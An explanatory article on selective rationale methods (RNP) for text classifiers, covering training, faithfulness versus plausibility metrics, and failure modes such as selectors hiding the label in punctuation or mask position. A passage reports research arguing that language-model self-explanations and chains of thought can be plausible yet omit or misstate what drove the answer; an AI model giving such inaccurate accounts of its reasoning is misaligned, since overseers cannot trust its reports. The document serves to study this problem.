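# Selective rationale methods and large language models as explainers of predictions

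## What does it mean to explain a prediction by selecting words?

Selective rationale methods build text classifiers that present each prediction with the words it is based on. A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a product review. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and it is hard to tell from their inner calculations why they produced a given label. A selective method splits the job between two networks. One chooses a few words of the text, the other predicts the label from those words alone, and the chosen words serve as the explanation. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, and later papers call it RNP after the title. They had in mind fields such as medicine, where a prediction may affect the choice of treatment and someone needs to be able to check its basis.

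A user can also ask a large language model for a label and a reason. These models are networks trained on very large amounts of text, and most can follow instructions. The reason often resembles the output of a selective method, and sometimes consists of the same words, but it may explain something different.

### One review and four explanations

A review on BeerAdvocate, a website where drinkers rate beers, opens with "Pours a rather crisp yellow almost orange with a thin head". The rest covers the beer's aroma, its taste and how well it would suit a summer session. The review is labelled positive for appearance. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) print it next to the human explanation of that label, which is the whole opening sentence. A selective method might pick "crisp yellow almost orange" and "thin head", and its second network would then have to predict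 "positive" from those six words alone.

A language model can answer in several forms. It can quote. Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, returned "pours a rather crisp yellow almost orange" when Liu and colleagues tried it on this review. It can also give a free-text reason, perhaps that the reviewer describes the colour in approving terms. Or it can produce a chain of thought, which is a run of intermediate reasoning written before the answer: the first sentence concerns the look of the beer, "crisp" is praise, "thin head" is a mild complaint, so on balance the label is positive. (The free-text reason and the chain of thought are invented here.)

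Free-text explanations can stray from the question more easily. In another appearance review from the same paper, the human explanation is the description of an opaque orange beer with a creamy head. Llama answered that the overall tone was positive, and its supporting phrases included "a very nice balance of the two styles", which is about taste. To score such answers as if they were selections, Liu and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-3.5, extract the quoted phrases. They add that answers in the wrong format were infrequent.

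A rationale is the part of the input text offered as the reason for a prediction. The selector is the network that chooses the rationale (some papers call it the "generator" or "extractor"), and the predictor is the network that predicts the label from the selected words alone. For a text of *l* words, the selector outputs a mask of *l* zeros and ones. Multiplying each word's vector by its mask value blanks out the words marked zero, and the predictor receives what remains. Sparsity is the share of words marked one.

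Both networks contain an encoder, which turns words into vectors (lists of numbers) that the rest of the network can use in its calculations. A pretrained encoder such as BERT has learned from general text before it is trained on the task. In their 2016 paper, Lei and colleagues instead use "encoder" for the whole predictor. They require a rationale to be short and to be enough for nearly the same prediction as the full text.

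A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own answer, written when asked, either as quoted words or as free text. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that calls a film review positive and lists "fantastic" and "memorable" as the words responsible.

### Agreement with people, and truth about the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be good. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. When the explanation is a set of selected words, researchers usually estimate plausibility by agreement with human rationales, meaning the overlap between the words a method selects and the words annotators marked.

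Suppose a classifier has learned to call the appearance positive whenever a review contains the word "excellent". The Pilsner review contains it in the closing remark about summer sessions. An explanation that quotes the opening sentence would match the human rationale exactly but misstate why the classifier made its prediction. The correct explanation would quote "excellent", which an annotator would reject because the word has nothing to do with how the beer looks.

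Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an example of the second situation in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. A trained RNP model correctly predicted that a review of a murky, honey-coloured beer was positive about its appearance, and gave a single full stop as its rationale. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked the case. The rationale accurately reported what the predictor used, because the full stop was the only input the predictor received.

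Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions does not show whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

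Two of their rules for testing faithfulness follow from this. The test should not rely on human judgements of an explanation's quality, because a person who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation. It also should not rely on correct answers provided by people, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies what it explains and will fail on some inputs, so the practical question is how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and texts.

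### Five measures on one sentence

Three of the standard measures concern agreement with human rationales:

- precision = selected words that the annotator also marked ÷ all selected words
- recall = selected words that the annotator also marked ÷ all words the annotator marked
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The other two concern faithfulness, and both work by removing words and running the classifier again. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, defines them as follows. Let *m(x)* be the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted label on the full text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale.

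- sufficiency = *m(x)* − *m(r)*, the probability lost when the classifier gets the rationale alone
- comprehensiveness = *m(x)* − *m(x without r)*, the probability lost when the classifier gets everything except the rationale

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the classifier stays nearly as confident in its prediction when given only the rationale, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the classifier's confidence drops when the rationale is removed. A negative comprehensiveness score means that removing the rationale made the classifier more confident.

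*Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (Hu and Yu, 2024) uses a toy review of ten words: "This beer poured out a beautiful clear dark gold color." The annotations and probabilities here are invented for illustration. Suppose the annotator marks "beautiful clear dark gold color" and the method selects "a beautiful clear dark". Three of the four selected words are among the annotator's five, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75, and recall is 3/5, or 0.60. F1 is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35, or 0.67. Suppose also that the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the full sentence, 0.90 on the four selected words and 0.60 on the other six. Sufficiency is then 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

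The table adds two other selections. The first is "beautiful" alone, with the same classifier, which gives 0.88 on that word and 0.85 on the rest of the sentence. The second is "This", with a different classifier that has learned to treat an opening "This" as a sign of a positive review. This second classifier gives 0.95 on the full sentence, 0.93 on "This" alone and 0.55 without it.

| Selected words | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
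|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a beautiful clear dark | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| beautiful | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| This (second classifier) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

"Beautiful" alone is enough for the prediction, but removing it changes little because "clear" and "gold" support the same prediction, so a single removal test is not enough. "This" has the best faithfulness scores in the table but no agreement with the annotator.

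Real measurements also show, if less starkly, that a method can agree better with people and still be a worse guide to what influenced the classifier. DeYoung and colleagues took one BERT-based classifier of film reviews and scored the words in the reviews by several attribution methods, which calculate how much each word contributed to a prediction. One used the network's attention weights. Another was LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Because these methods score every word instead of selecting some, the benchmark averages the removal tests over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. It measures agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs. Attention agreed better with the annotators, scoring 0.417, while LIME's 0.280 barely beat the 0.259 for random scores.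 LIME did better on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores.

None of these measures has an obvious threshold for a good score. People also disagree about rationales. When DeYoung and colleagues scored individual annotators against the majority vote, the average F1 was 0.80 for film reviews and 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The removal tests have another weakness. Cutting the adjectives from a sentence makes it odd, and a classifier may lose confidence for that reason. Researchers still use these tests. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) applies sufficiency to human rationales to find out whether they contain enough for a model to learn from.

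### The beer and hotel reviews

Much of the research on selective rationales relies on two collections. BeerAdvocate has about 1.5 million reviews, with separate star ratings for aspects such as appearance, aroma and palate (the feel of the beer in the mouth). HotelReview covers hotels, with labels for location, service and cleanliness. Current work mostly turns the ratings into positive and negative labels and treats each aspect as its own dataset. The training data contain only texts and labels. Human rationales exist only in the test set, where they serve to score the selections. Liu and colleagues give these figures for the test sets in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*:

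| Dataset | Positive / negative reviews | Average length in tokens | Share of text in human rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 923 / 13 | 126 | 18.5% |
| Beer, aroma | 848 / 29 | 127 | 15.6% |
| Beer, palate | 785 / 20 | 128 | 12.4% |
| Hotel, location | 104 / 96 | 155 | 8.5% |
| Hotel, service | 101 / 99 | 152 | 11.5% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 99 / 101 | 147 | 8.9% |

A typical human rationale is between 13 and 23 tokens long, where a token is a word, a punctuation mark, or sometimes a piece of a word. The beer test sets also consist mostly of one label. Agreement scores for appearance come almost entirely from positive reviews, though the training set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

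Lei and colleagues describe the beer annotations as recording which aspect each sentence covers, not which words make the verdict good or bad. Llama's quotation from the Pilsner review has perfect precision, but its recall is only 64 percent because it omits "with a thin head," four of the sentence's eleven words. That does not seem like much of a failure. Lei and colleagues reported only precision, counting a selected word as correct if it fell in a sentence about the right aspect. Their best model reached 96.3 percent on appearance while selecting 14 percent of the words.

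Ratings for different aspects of a beer also tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 63.5 percent, so words about aroma can help predict the appearance score. Many later papers therefore use a version of the data from which Lei and colleagues had removed such misleading correlations.

Agreement scores depend heavily on how many words a method may select. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues ran standard RNP on beer appearance and got an F1 of 48.8 with about 10 percent of the words selected, 72.1 with 20 percent, and 65.7 with 30 percent. Much of that difference is arithmetic, because a selection of 10 percent cannot cover much more than half of a rationale that takes up 18.5 percent of the text. Comparing two methods by F1 makes sense only if they select a similar percentage of words.

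Language models complicate both the sparsity rule and the rule that human rationales stay in the test set. A zero-shot model gets only an instruction. A few-shot model also gets a few worked examples in its prompt, and a fine-tuned model has had further training on the task's data. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues gave Llama a two-shot prompt with one positive and one negative review, each with its rationale, whereas RNP is never given rationales. They trained their fine-tuned version on the labels alone. They did not limit the length of Llama's rationales in either case, reasoning that language models are bad at counting.

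### What the explanation is about

RNP and a self-explanation explain different things. RNP, which Liu and colleagues call "data-centric", is meant to find the words in a beer review that go with the drinker's star rating, whichever model does the classifying. A self-explanation is about one model's own answer. If a user asks Llama why it called the beer positive, words that go with high ratings in general do not answer the question unless they also produced Llama's reply.

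Agreement with human rationales is therefore a reasonable, if rough, test of RNP's aim, but for a self-explanation it tests whether the model can point to the words a person would have cited. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a language model that does this well deserves credit for generating rationales, but not for explaining decisions. It draws a parallel with psychology experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed. Similarly, *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can set out a valid path to the answer without being the computation the model performed, and that it can leave out factors that affected the result.

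Checking a self-explanation against the model is also harder than counting overlapping words, because there is no record of the true reasons to compare it with. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that gradient-based methods are almost impossible to use because these models are so large and many are proprietary. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) instead check whether a model's behaviour is consistent with its explanation, which requires only sending the model text and reading its replies.

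The two aims can overlap. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) pursues both by looking for human-readable rationales that are also faithful to an existing model. RNP's rationales also give some information about a model, since unselected words cannot reach its predictor, but only about that predictor. A rationale from a small selector cannot explain why Llama called the Pilsner good-looking. Even within RNP, the words a predictor used may have no real connection to the label, as with the full stop. This prompted Liu and colleagues to ask whether a rationale that is faithful to the model is also faithful to the data.

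## How are a selector and a predictor trained together?

RNP learns which words to select without any examples of good selections. The only feedback on a selection is how well the predictor does with it. This feedback is hard to pass back to the selector because a word is either in the rationale or out of it, while standard training methods rely on small, gradual adjustments.

### One training step

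An example is Hu and Yu's toy review, "This beer poured out a beautiful clear dark gold color," which is labeled "positive". The numbers below are invented.

1. The selector reads the whole sentence and gives each word a probability of selection. "Beautiful" gets 0.8, "clear" 0.7, "dark" 0.6, "gold" 0.55 and "This" 0.05.
2. For each word, the training program draws a one or a zero with that probability. Suppose the ones fall on "beautiful", "clear" and "dark". "Gold" had a better than even chance but came out zero this time.
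3. The program blanks out the other seven words, and the predictor turns the three that remain into a probability for each label, say 0.80 for "positive".
4. The program computes the cross-entropy loss, which for one review is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Here that is −ln 0.80, or 0.22. A probability of 0.50 would have cost 0.69.
5. The program works out the gradient, meaning how the loss would change with each parameter of the two networks, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

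In practice, each training step averages over a batch of texts. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues used batches of 128 beer reviews or 256 hotel reviews.

The selector sees the full text but never the label, while the predictor learns from the label but never sees the full text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *FR* that each network therefore depends on the other for the information it lacks. Early in training, neither can give the other much useful information. When Lei and colleagues tracked their model on beer aroma, its rationales had low precision in the first passes through the data and improved only after a period of exploration.

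Instead of the loss described above, their original version used the squared error in predicting the star rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The later switch to positive and negative labels seems to have made the task harder. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, rebuilt the method both ways and selected about 10 percent of the words in reviews of appearance. Precision was 90.1 percent with ratings and 86.1 percent with two labels. They suggest that ratings give the selector finer feedback.

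The draws in step 2 are independent, so whether the program picks "dark" doesn't depend on whether it picked "clear". Lei and colleagues also built a selector in which each choice depends on the ones before it. This version generally learned faster, but the two ended with similar results, 1.5 points apart in precision on appearance.

### Mutual information and cross-entropy

Many papers describe RNP's aim as maximum mutual information, or MMI. The mutual information between a label *Y* and a rationale *Z* is the amount by which knowing the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label:

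I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

*H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half of the reviews are positive, the label has 1 bit of entropy before anyone reads the review. If the rationale always makes one label 90 percent likely, 0.47 bits remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The dataset fixes H(Y), so the selector can raise the mutual information only by lowering H(Y | Z).

Nobody knows the true probability of a label given a rationale, so H(Y | Z) has to be estimated. The predictor's loss supplies the estimate. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues split the cross-entropy into two parts:

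cross-entropy = H(Y | Z) + D(true probabilities ‖ predicted probabilities)

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two match. Suppose the predictor says 80 percent in the example above when the truth is 90. The cross-entropy is then 0.52 bits, made up of 0.47 bits of real uncertainty and 0.05 bits of predictor error. Training the predictor can remove the 0.05. To go below 0.47, the selector has to find words that reveal more about the label. Both networks can therefore minimise the same quantity:

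minimise over selector and predictor: cross-entropy(Y, predictor(selector(X)))

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, derive the same loss differently. They treat the mask as a hidden variable and average the probability of the correct label over all masks the selector might produce. The logarithm of that average is hard to compute, so training instead maximizes the average of the logarithms, a lower bound that is easier to estimate from samples.

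Cross-entropy equals entropy only for an ideal predictor. Partway through training, a good selection can have a high loss because the predictor has not yet learned to use those words. Mutual information also does not measure meaning, so a full stop that predicts the label as reliably as "beautiful" scores just as well. This allows degeneration and has led some researchers to replace the objective.

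### Why a yes-or-no choice blocks the gradient

To decide whether to select "clear", the program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and select the word if the number is below the selection probability, here 0.7. If it draws 0.4, the mask value is one. With the same draw, raising the probability from 0.70 to 0.71 leaves the mask value at one, so the predictor receives the same input and the loss does not change.

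Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which multiplies the slopes of all the calculations that lead from a parameter to the loss. The slope of the mask value with respect to the probability is zero except at the point where the mask value flips, where the slope is undefined. The selector's gradient from the prediction loss is therefore zero, however bad its choices are. The predictor does not have this problem, because the mask is only an input to it.

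Averaging the loss over every possible mask would remove the jumps, because the average changes smoothly with the probabilities. But a ten-word sentence has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, masks, and a 126-token beer review has about 8.5 × 10³⁷, which is too many to average over.

### The score-function estimator

Lei and colleagues sample a few masks and use the cost of each one as a weight. Write *p(z | x)* for the probability that the selector produces mask *z* for text *x*. The expected cost is the sum, over all masks, of cost(z) × p(z | x). For a given mask and predictor the cost is a fixed number, so a change in the selector affects only the probabilities:

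gradient of expected cost = sum over masks of cost(z) × gradient of p(z | x)

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so the gradient of p(z | x) equals p(z | x) × gradient of log p(z | x). Substituting this turns the sum back into an average:

gradient of expected cost = average over sampled masks of cost(z) × gradient of log p(z | x)

The program can estimate such an average from samples without differentiating the mask. Training then makes high-cost masks less likely relative to low-cost ones. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, where it is called REINFORCE or policy gradient.

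The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose a word has a selection probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 with the word and 1.0 without it. The true slope of the expected loss is 0.2 − 1.0, or −0.8, so the probability should go up. When the selector picks the word, the estimate is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or +0.4. When it does not, the estimate is −1.0 ÷ 0.5, or −2.0. The average is −0.8, but about half of the samples push the probability down instead of up.

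Longer texts make this worse because a single training signal covers more than a hundred choices, so a useless word that the selector picks alongside "beautiful" gets the same credit. Lei and colleagues suggested adding standard techniques to reduce the variance. Yu and colleagues also used policy gradient, and they kept training stable by replacing the loss in the reward with accuracy, which is bounded.

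### Gumbel-softmax

A second solution replaces the draw with a formula that has a useful slope. For a word with selection probability *p*, the Gumbel-softmax formula comes down to:

m = sigmoid( [ log(p ÷ (1 − p)) + log(u ÷ (1 − u)) ] ÷ τ )

Here *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, the sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. In this method, called reparameterisation, all the randomness comes from *u*, which does not depend on the selector. For a given *u*, the mask value *m* rises smoothly as *p* rises, so backpropagation works as usual.

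For "clear", with *p* = 0.7 and a draw of *u* = 0.6, the mask value is 0.78 at a temperature of 1 and above 0.999 at a temperature of 0.1. Lower temperatures push the mask closer to 0 or 1, but they also bring back the original problem, because the curve becomes flat nearly everywhere except for one steep step.

A mask value of 0.78 only partly selects a word, and a value of 0.05 would still pass a faint version of an excluded word to the predictor. A common remedy, called the "straight-through" approach, is to round the value when computing the prediction but use the slope of the unrounded value when computing the gradient. *Breaking Free from MMI* defines the mask as strictly zeros and ones and uses a temperature of 1, which implies some rounding of this kind. The drawback is that the gradient is computed for a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the prediction. Bastings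 and colleagues avoided this approach because its gradient estimates are biased, meaning that they are off even on average.

Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, used Gumbel-softmax to train RNP "to encourage fast and stable convergence". They needed machine-made rationales for tens of thousands of beer reviews to build their main model, which learned to turn human rationales into attention weights. Gumbel-softmax has since become a common choice for training RNP, and both *FR* and *Breaking Free from MMI* use it.

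### The rectified Kumaraswamy distribution

Bastings and colleagues wanted smooth gradients and exact zeros without rounding. They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, and the selector outputs a pair of them for each word instead of a single probability. The program then produces a mask value in three steps:

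- It draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
- It stretches the result to a slightly wider range, for example from −0.1 to 1.1, with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
- It sets anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1.

With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, a draw of *u* = 0.1 gives *t* = −0.06 and a mask value of 0. A draw of 0.5 gives *t* = 0.575, which stays as it is, and a draw of 0.9 gives *t* = 1.08, which becomes 1. Over many draws, about 16 percent of the mask values are exactly 0, 21 percent are exactly 1 and the rest lie in between. Bastings and colleagues call this distribution HardKuma.

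The clipping in the last step is flat, so gradient passes from the prediction back to a word's *a* and *b* only when the draw lands strictly between 0 and 1. The chance of an exact zero has a simple formula in *a* and *b*, which gives a smooth expression for the expected number of selected words. A length penalty can use this expression directly, whatever the draw.

HardKuma can mask a word partially, so its rationales are not always strict selections. At test time the model takes the most likely of three outcomes for each word: a mask value of zero, one, or something in between. If the value is in between, the predictor receives a scaled version of the word's vector. Only words with a value of zero are absent from the predictor's input, and Bastings and colleagues count all other words as selected.

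They compared HardKuma with their own rebuilt version of the Lei model at matching selection rates:

| Aspect of the beer | Words selected | Precision, rebuilt Lei model | Precision, HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13% | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Aroma | 7% | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| Palate | 7% | 80.5 | 89.8 |

Bastings and colleagues also tested both models on single sentences from film reviews, graded on a five-point sentiment scale. With about 40 percent of the text, HardKuma reached a test accuracy of 45.8 percent and the Lei version 42.2, against 47.4 for a classifier that read everything. These results favour HardKuma, but the models differ in more than the gradient, because HardKuma also had a better way of controlling how much text it selected. When they tried to give the Lei version the same control, training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

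### The penalty for length and fragmentation

Cross-entropy alone gives the selector no reason to leave anything out. Selecting the whole text would turn RNP into an ordinary classifier. RNP therefore adds a penalty to the loss. Liu and colleagues give what they call the most widely used form in *Breaking Free from MMI*:

penalty = λ₁ × | selected share − s | + λ₂ × number of switches in the mask

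The target *s* is the share of words the researcher wants selected. A switch is any place where the mask changes from zero to one or back, so the second term discourages selecting scattered words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term matters relative to the prediction.

For the toy review with "beautiful clear dark" selected, the mask is 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0. The selected share is 3 out of 10, or 0.3, so the gap from *s* = 0.2 is 0.1. The mask switches twice, on at "beautiful" and off at "gold", so the penalty is 0.1λ₁ + 2λ₂. The table compares this with other selections, using made-up weights of λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.05.

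| Selected words | Share | Gap from 0.2 | Switches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful clear dark | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| beautiful clear | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2 | 0.10 |
| beer / beautiful / gold | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.40 |
| none | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| all ten | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |

With these weights, adding "dark" to "beautiful clear" is worthwhile only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.10. The penalty for selecting nothing is no larger than the penalty for selecting three adjacent words, so only the prediction loss prevents the selector from doing so.

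Other versions of the penalty treat length differently. Lei and colleagues set no target. They applied a fixed penalty for every selected word and another for every switch, and adjusted both until the rationales were "neither too long nor too short". Yu and colleagues penalised only words and switches above a set limit, so a shorter rationale incurred no penalty. *Breaking Free from MMI* penalises a selection that falls below the target as much as one that exceeds it by the same amount.

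Bastings and colleagues also set a target, but their method learns the weight during training. It uses Lagrangian relaxation, which raises the weight while the expected selection is too long and lowers it while the selection is too short. In their beer experiments, HardKuma selected exactly the target percentage. With fixed weights, the target is only a soft constraint, and researchers have to adjust *s* until the model selects the share they want.

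### Where the target comes from

Lei and colleagues describe the learning of rationales as "entirely unsupervised", in the sense that no annotator tells the selector which words to choose. But someone has to decide how many words it should choose, and researchers usually take that number from human rationales.

In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues adjusted *s* until their models selected about 15 percent of the text, because human rationales in those datasets take up roughly 10 to 20 percent. *FR* followed the human share more closely, selecting 18.4 percent of the words for beer appearance and 12.1 percent for palate, both within half a point of the annotations. Yu and colleagues also considered the human share for appearance when they chose to test at 10 and 20 percent. For a second dataset, which had no annotated rationales, they had people estimate a suitable share from a small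 sample. They tuned their other settings on predictive accuracy alone.

A single target share of words for the whole dataset provides far less information than a set of marked words, and it doesn't indicate that "crisp yellow" matters more than "summer session". It still gives a method an advantage on agreement scores that depend on how many words are selected, such as F1. Because every text has the same target, training pushes the selector towards choosing the same share of words from a review that mentions the beer's appearance in three words as from one that spends half its length on it.

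The criteria used to train selectors have also shaped human annotations. Bao and colleagues had five students mark rationales in 200 reviews for each of six beer and hotel aspects. Following Lei and colleagues, they asked for rationales that were short and coherent but sufficient to support the label. When a selector trained to produce short, unbroken selections agrees with annotations like these, some of the agreement may come from the shared criteria.

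## What does a selected rationale guarantee about the prediction?

In a selective model, the predictor receives only the selected words, so it computes its prediction from them alone. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, argue that such rationales are faithful by design. However complicated the predictor is, nobody has to test afterwards whether it used the displayed words. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues call this property "certification of exclusion" and describe it as a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. The guarantee holds for the predictor's calculation but not for the model as a whole, because the selector reads every word.

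### What the guarantee covers

Write m(x) for the mask that the selector produces for text x. The model's output is then

prediction = predictor( m(x) ⊙ x )

where ⊙ stands for the masking. Two texts that lead to the same masked input must get the same prediction. Suppose the selector picks "beautiful clear dark" from the toy review, and someone changes "poured" to "dribbled". If the selector still picks the same three words, the predictor's output does not change at all.

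But x appears twice in the formula. The selector also reads "dribbled" and may now pick different words, which can change the prediction. An unselected word can therefore affect the prediction only indirectly, through the choice of rationale.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how the predictor uses the words in the rationale. The predictor may rely on "beautiful" and ignore "dark". Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily explain why the selector chose a particular rationale, and that they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses it.

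Their own method, FRESH, shows that the guarantee does not depend on how well the words are selected. They train one classifier on full texts and score each word's importance to it, using attention weights or gradients. They then train a second classifier on only the highest-scoring words, often 20 percent of the text. The scores may badly misrepresent the first classifier, but the second classifier reads only these words, so the guarantee holds for it and for no other model. It would hold even if the words were chosen at random.

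### Why masking comes before the encoder

An encoder such as BERT gives each word a vector that depends on the words around it. Jain and colleagues point out that the vector for one word may contain information from any or all of the others.

The program has to blank out the unselected words before it runs the predictor's encoder. If it instead encodes the whole Pilsner review and keeps only the vectors for "crisp yellow", the vector for "crisp" may already contain information about "excellent" from the end of the review. If the predictor uses that information, the explanation is wrong, because the user sees only "crisp yellow".

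In *FR*, Liu and colleagues use one encoder for both the selector and the predictor, but the predictor never receives the vectors computed from the full text. The encoder runs once on the full text for the selector and again on the masked text for the predictor, with a vector of zeros in place of each removed word. *TEFM* (2026), which applies rationales to structured data, also re-encodes the masked record before a language model makes a prediction from it. Re-encoding means selection takes more compute, since every candidate mask needs its own encoding and its own run of the language model.

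Blanking out a word removes its content but leaves a visible gap. The predictor can still tell which positions the selector chose.

### A full stop that means "positive"

The full-stop rationale from the murky beer review shows what can go wrong even when the guarantee holds. In an invented example, 200 reviews, half of them positive, all contain both full stops and commas. The presence of a full stop doesn't help predict the label, because half the reviews that contain one are positive. The selector picks a full stop from 90 of the 100 positive reviews and a comma from the other 10. From the negative reviews, it picks a comma in 90 cases and a full stop in 10.

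Among the rationales, a full stop now goes with a positive label 90 percent of the time, although full stops are unrelated to the labels in the reviews. The predictor learns that "." means positive and "," means negative, and it is right nine times out of ten. Liu and colleagues give an example of the same pattern, in which the selector includes a full stop in the rationale for a positive review and omits it for a negative one, and the predictor bases its prediction on whether the full stop is there.

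To choose the right mark, the selector had to infer from the rest of the review whether the drinker liked the beer's appearance. The words behind that inference, perhaps "murky" or "honey", never appear in the explanation.

Joint training can settle on a code, such as a full stop meaning "positive", without anyone designing it. The guarantee can't reveal such a code, but a simple swap can. If someone gives the predictor a full stop from a negative review, it will still answer "positive". Liu and colleagues automate this test by training a third network to find selections that make the predictor give the wrong label. On the beer reviews, this network succeeded very often against standard RNP.

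### The mask as a code

The selector can also encode the label in the position of the words it picks, without using punctuation. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues give a toy case in which the selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then ignore the word and read the label from its position. In a 126-token review, the position of one selected token can carry almost 7 bits of information, and a positive or negative label needs only 1.

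Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues demonstrate this with images of handwritten digits in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). They trained L2X, an existing method, to select one pixel per image, and its predictor identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0 percent accuracy. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits, so the selector had already recognised the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

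They also prove that the training objective can favour this outcome. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more labels than input features, and the penalty rises with every feature selected, then the best solution selects at most one feature. Lei and colleagues' original penalty rises this way because it adds a fixed amount for each selected word. The later penalty, which sets a target share of words to select, does not favour one-word rationales. But the selection can still encode the label, since thirteen selected words can form far more patterns than one.

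Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether trained text models put label information into their masks. They hid the words and trained a separate network to guess each model's decision from the mask alone. On film reviews, where chance is 50 percent, the network scored 69.1 percent for Lei and colleagues' method and 54.2 percent for FRESH. On news stories with four topics, where chance is 25 percent, it scored 41.4 and 35.4 percent, respectively. On medical abstracts, it did no better than chance for Lei and colleagues' method.

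Jacovi and Goldberg note that this does not prove the predictors use the mask pattern. The patterns may also differ because of where the relevant words appear. If reviewers tend to put complaints at the end, for example, a selector that chooses words only for their relevance will produce different patterns for the two labels.

A word can also matter to every prediction without ever appearing in a rationale. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, means that heart scans are the best guide to the patient's risk, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose which kind of image to pass on, but leave out the level itself. The predictor can then infer what it needs from the kind of image it receives. A doctor who sees only the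 selected features would not learn that troponin affected the prediction.

### A hidden classifier

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, argue that the rationale should not count as an explanation at all unless people understand how the selector chose it. Their main argument is a model that anyone could build:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
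2. Build a selector that runs this classifier and picks the first word of the text if the answer is positive, or the first two words if it is negative.
3. Train a predictor to recover the classifier's answer from the selected words.

The result is about as accurate as the ordinary classifier and just as opaque, though it has the same structure as RNP. The nonsensical rationales would reveal that something is wrong, so Zheng and colleagues change step 2. The selector now picks the three most positive words in the text if the hidden classifier predicts "positive", and the three most negative words otherwise. These rationales look sensible, but the decision still comes from the hidden classifier. A single neural network could learn to imitate the classifier and selector combined, and the design would then no longer look suspicious.

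Yu and colleagues tried to prevent such codes by adding a network that penalises the selector for leaving useful words out of the rationale. Zheng and colleagues reply that a selector could include all the useful words and still add the one- or two-word cue. The longer rationale would help disguise the cue.

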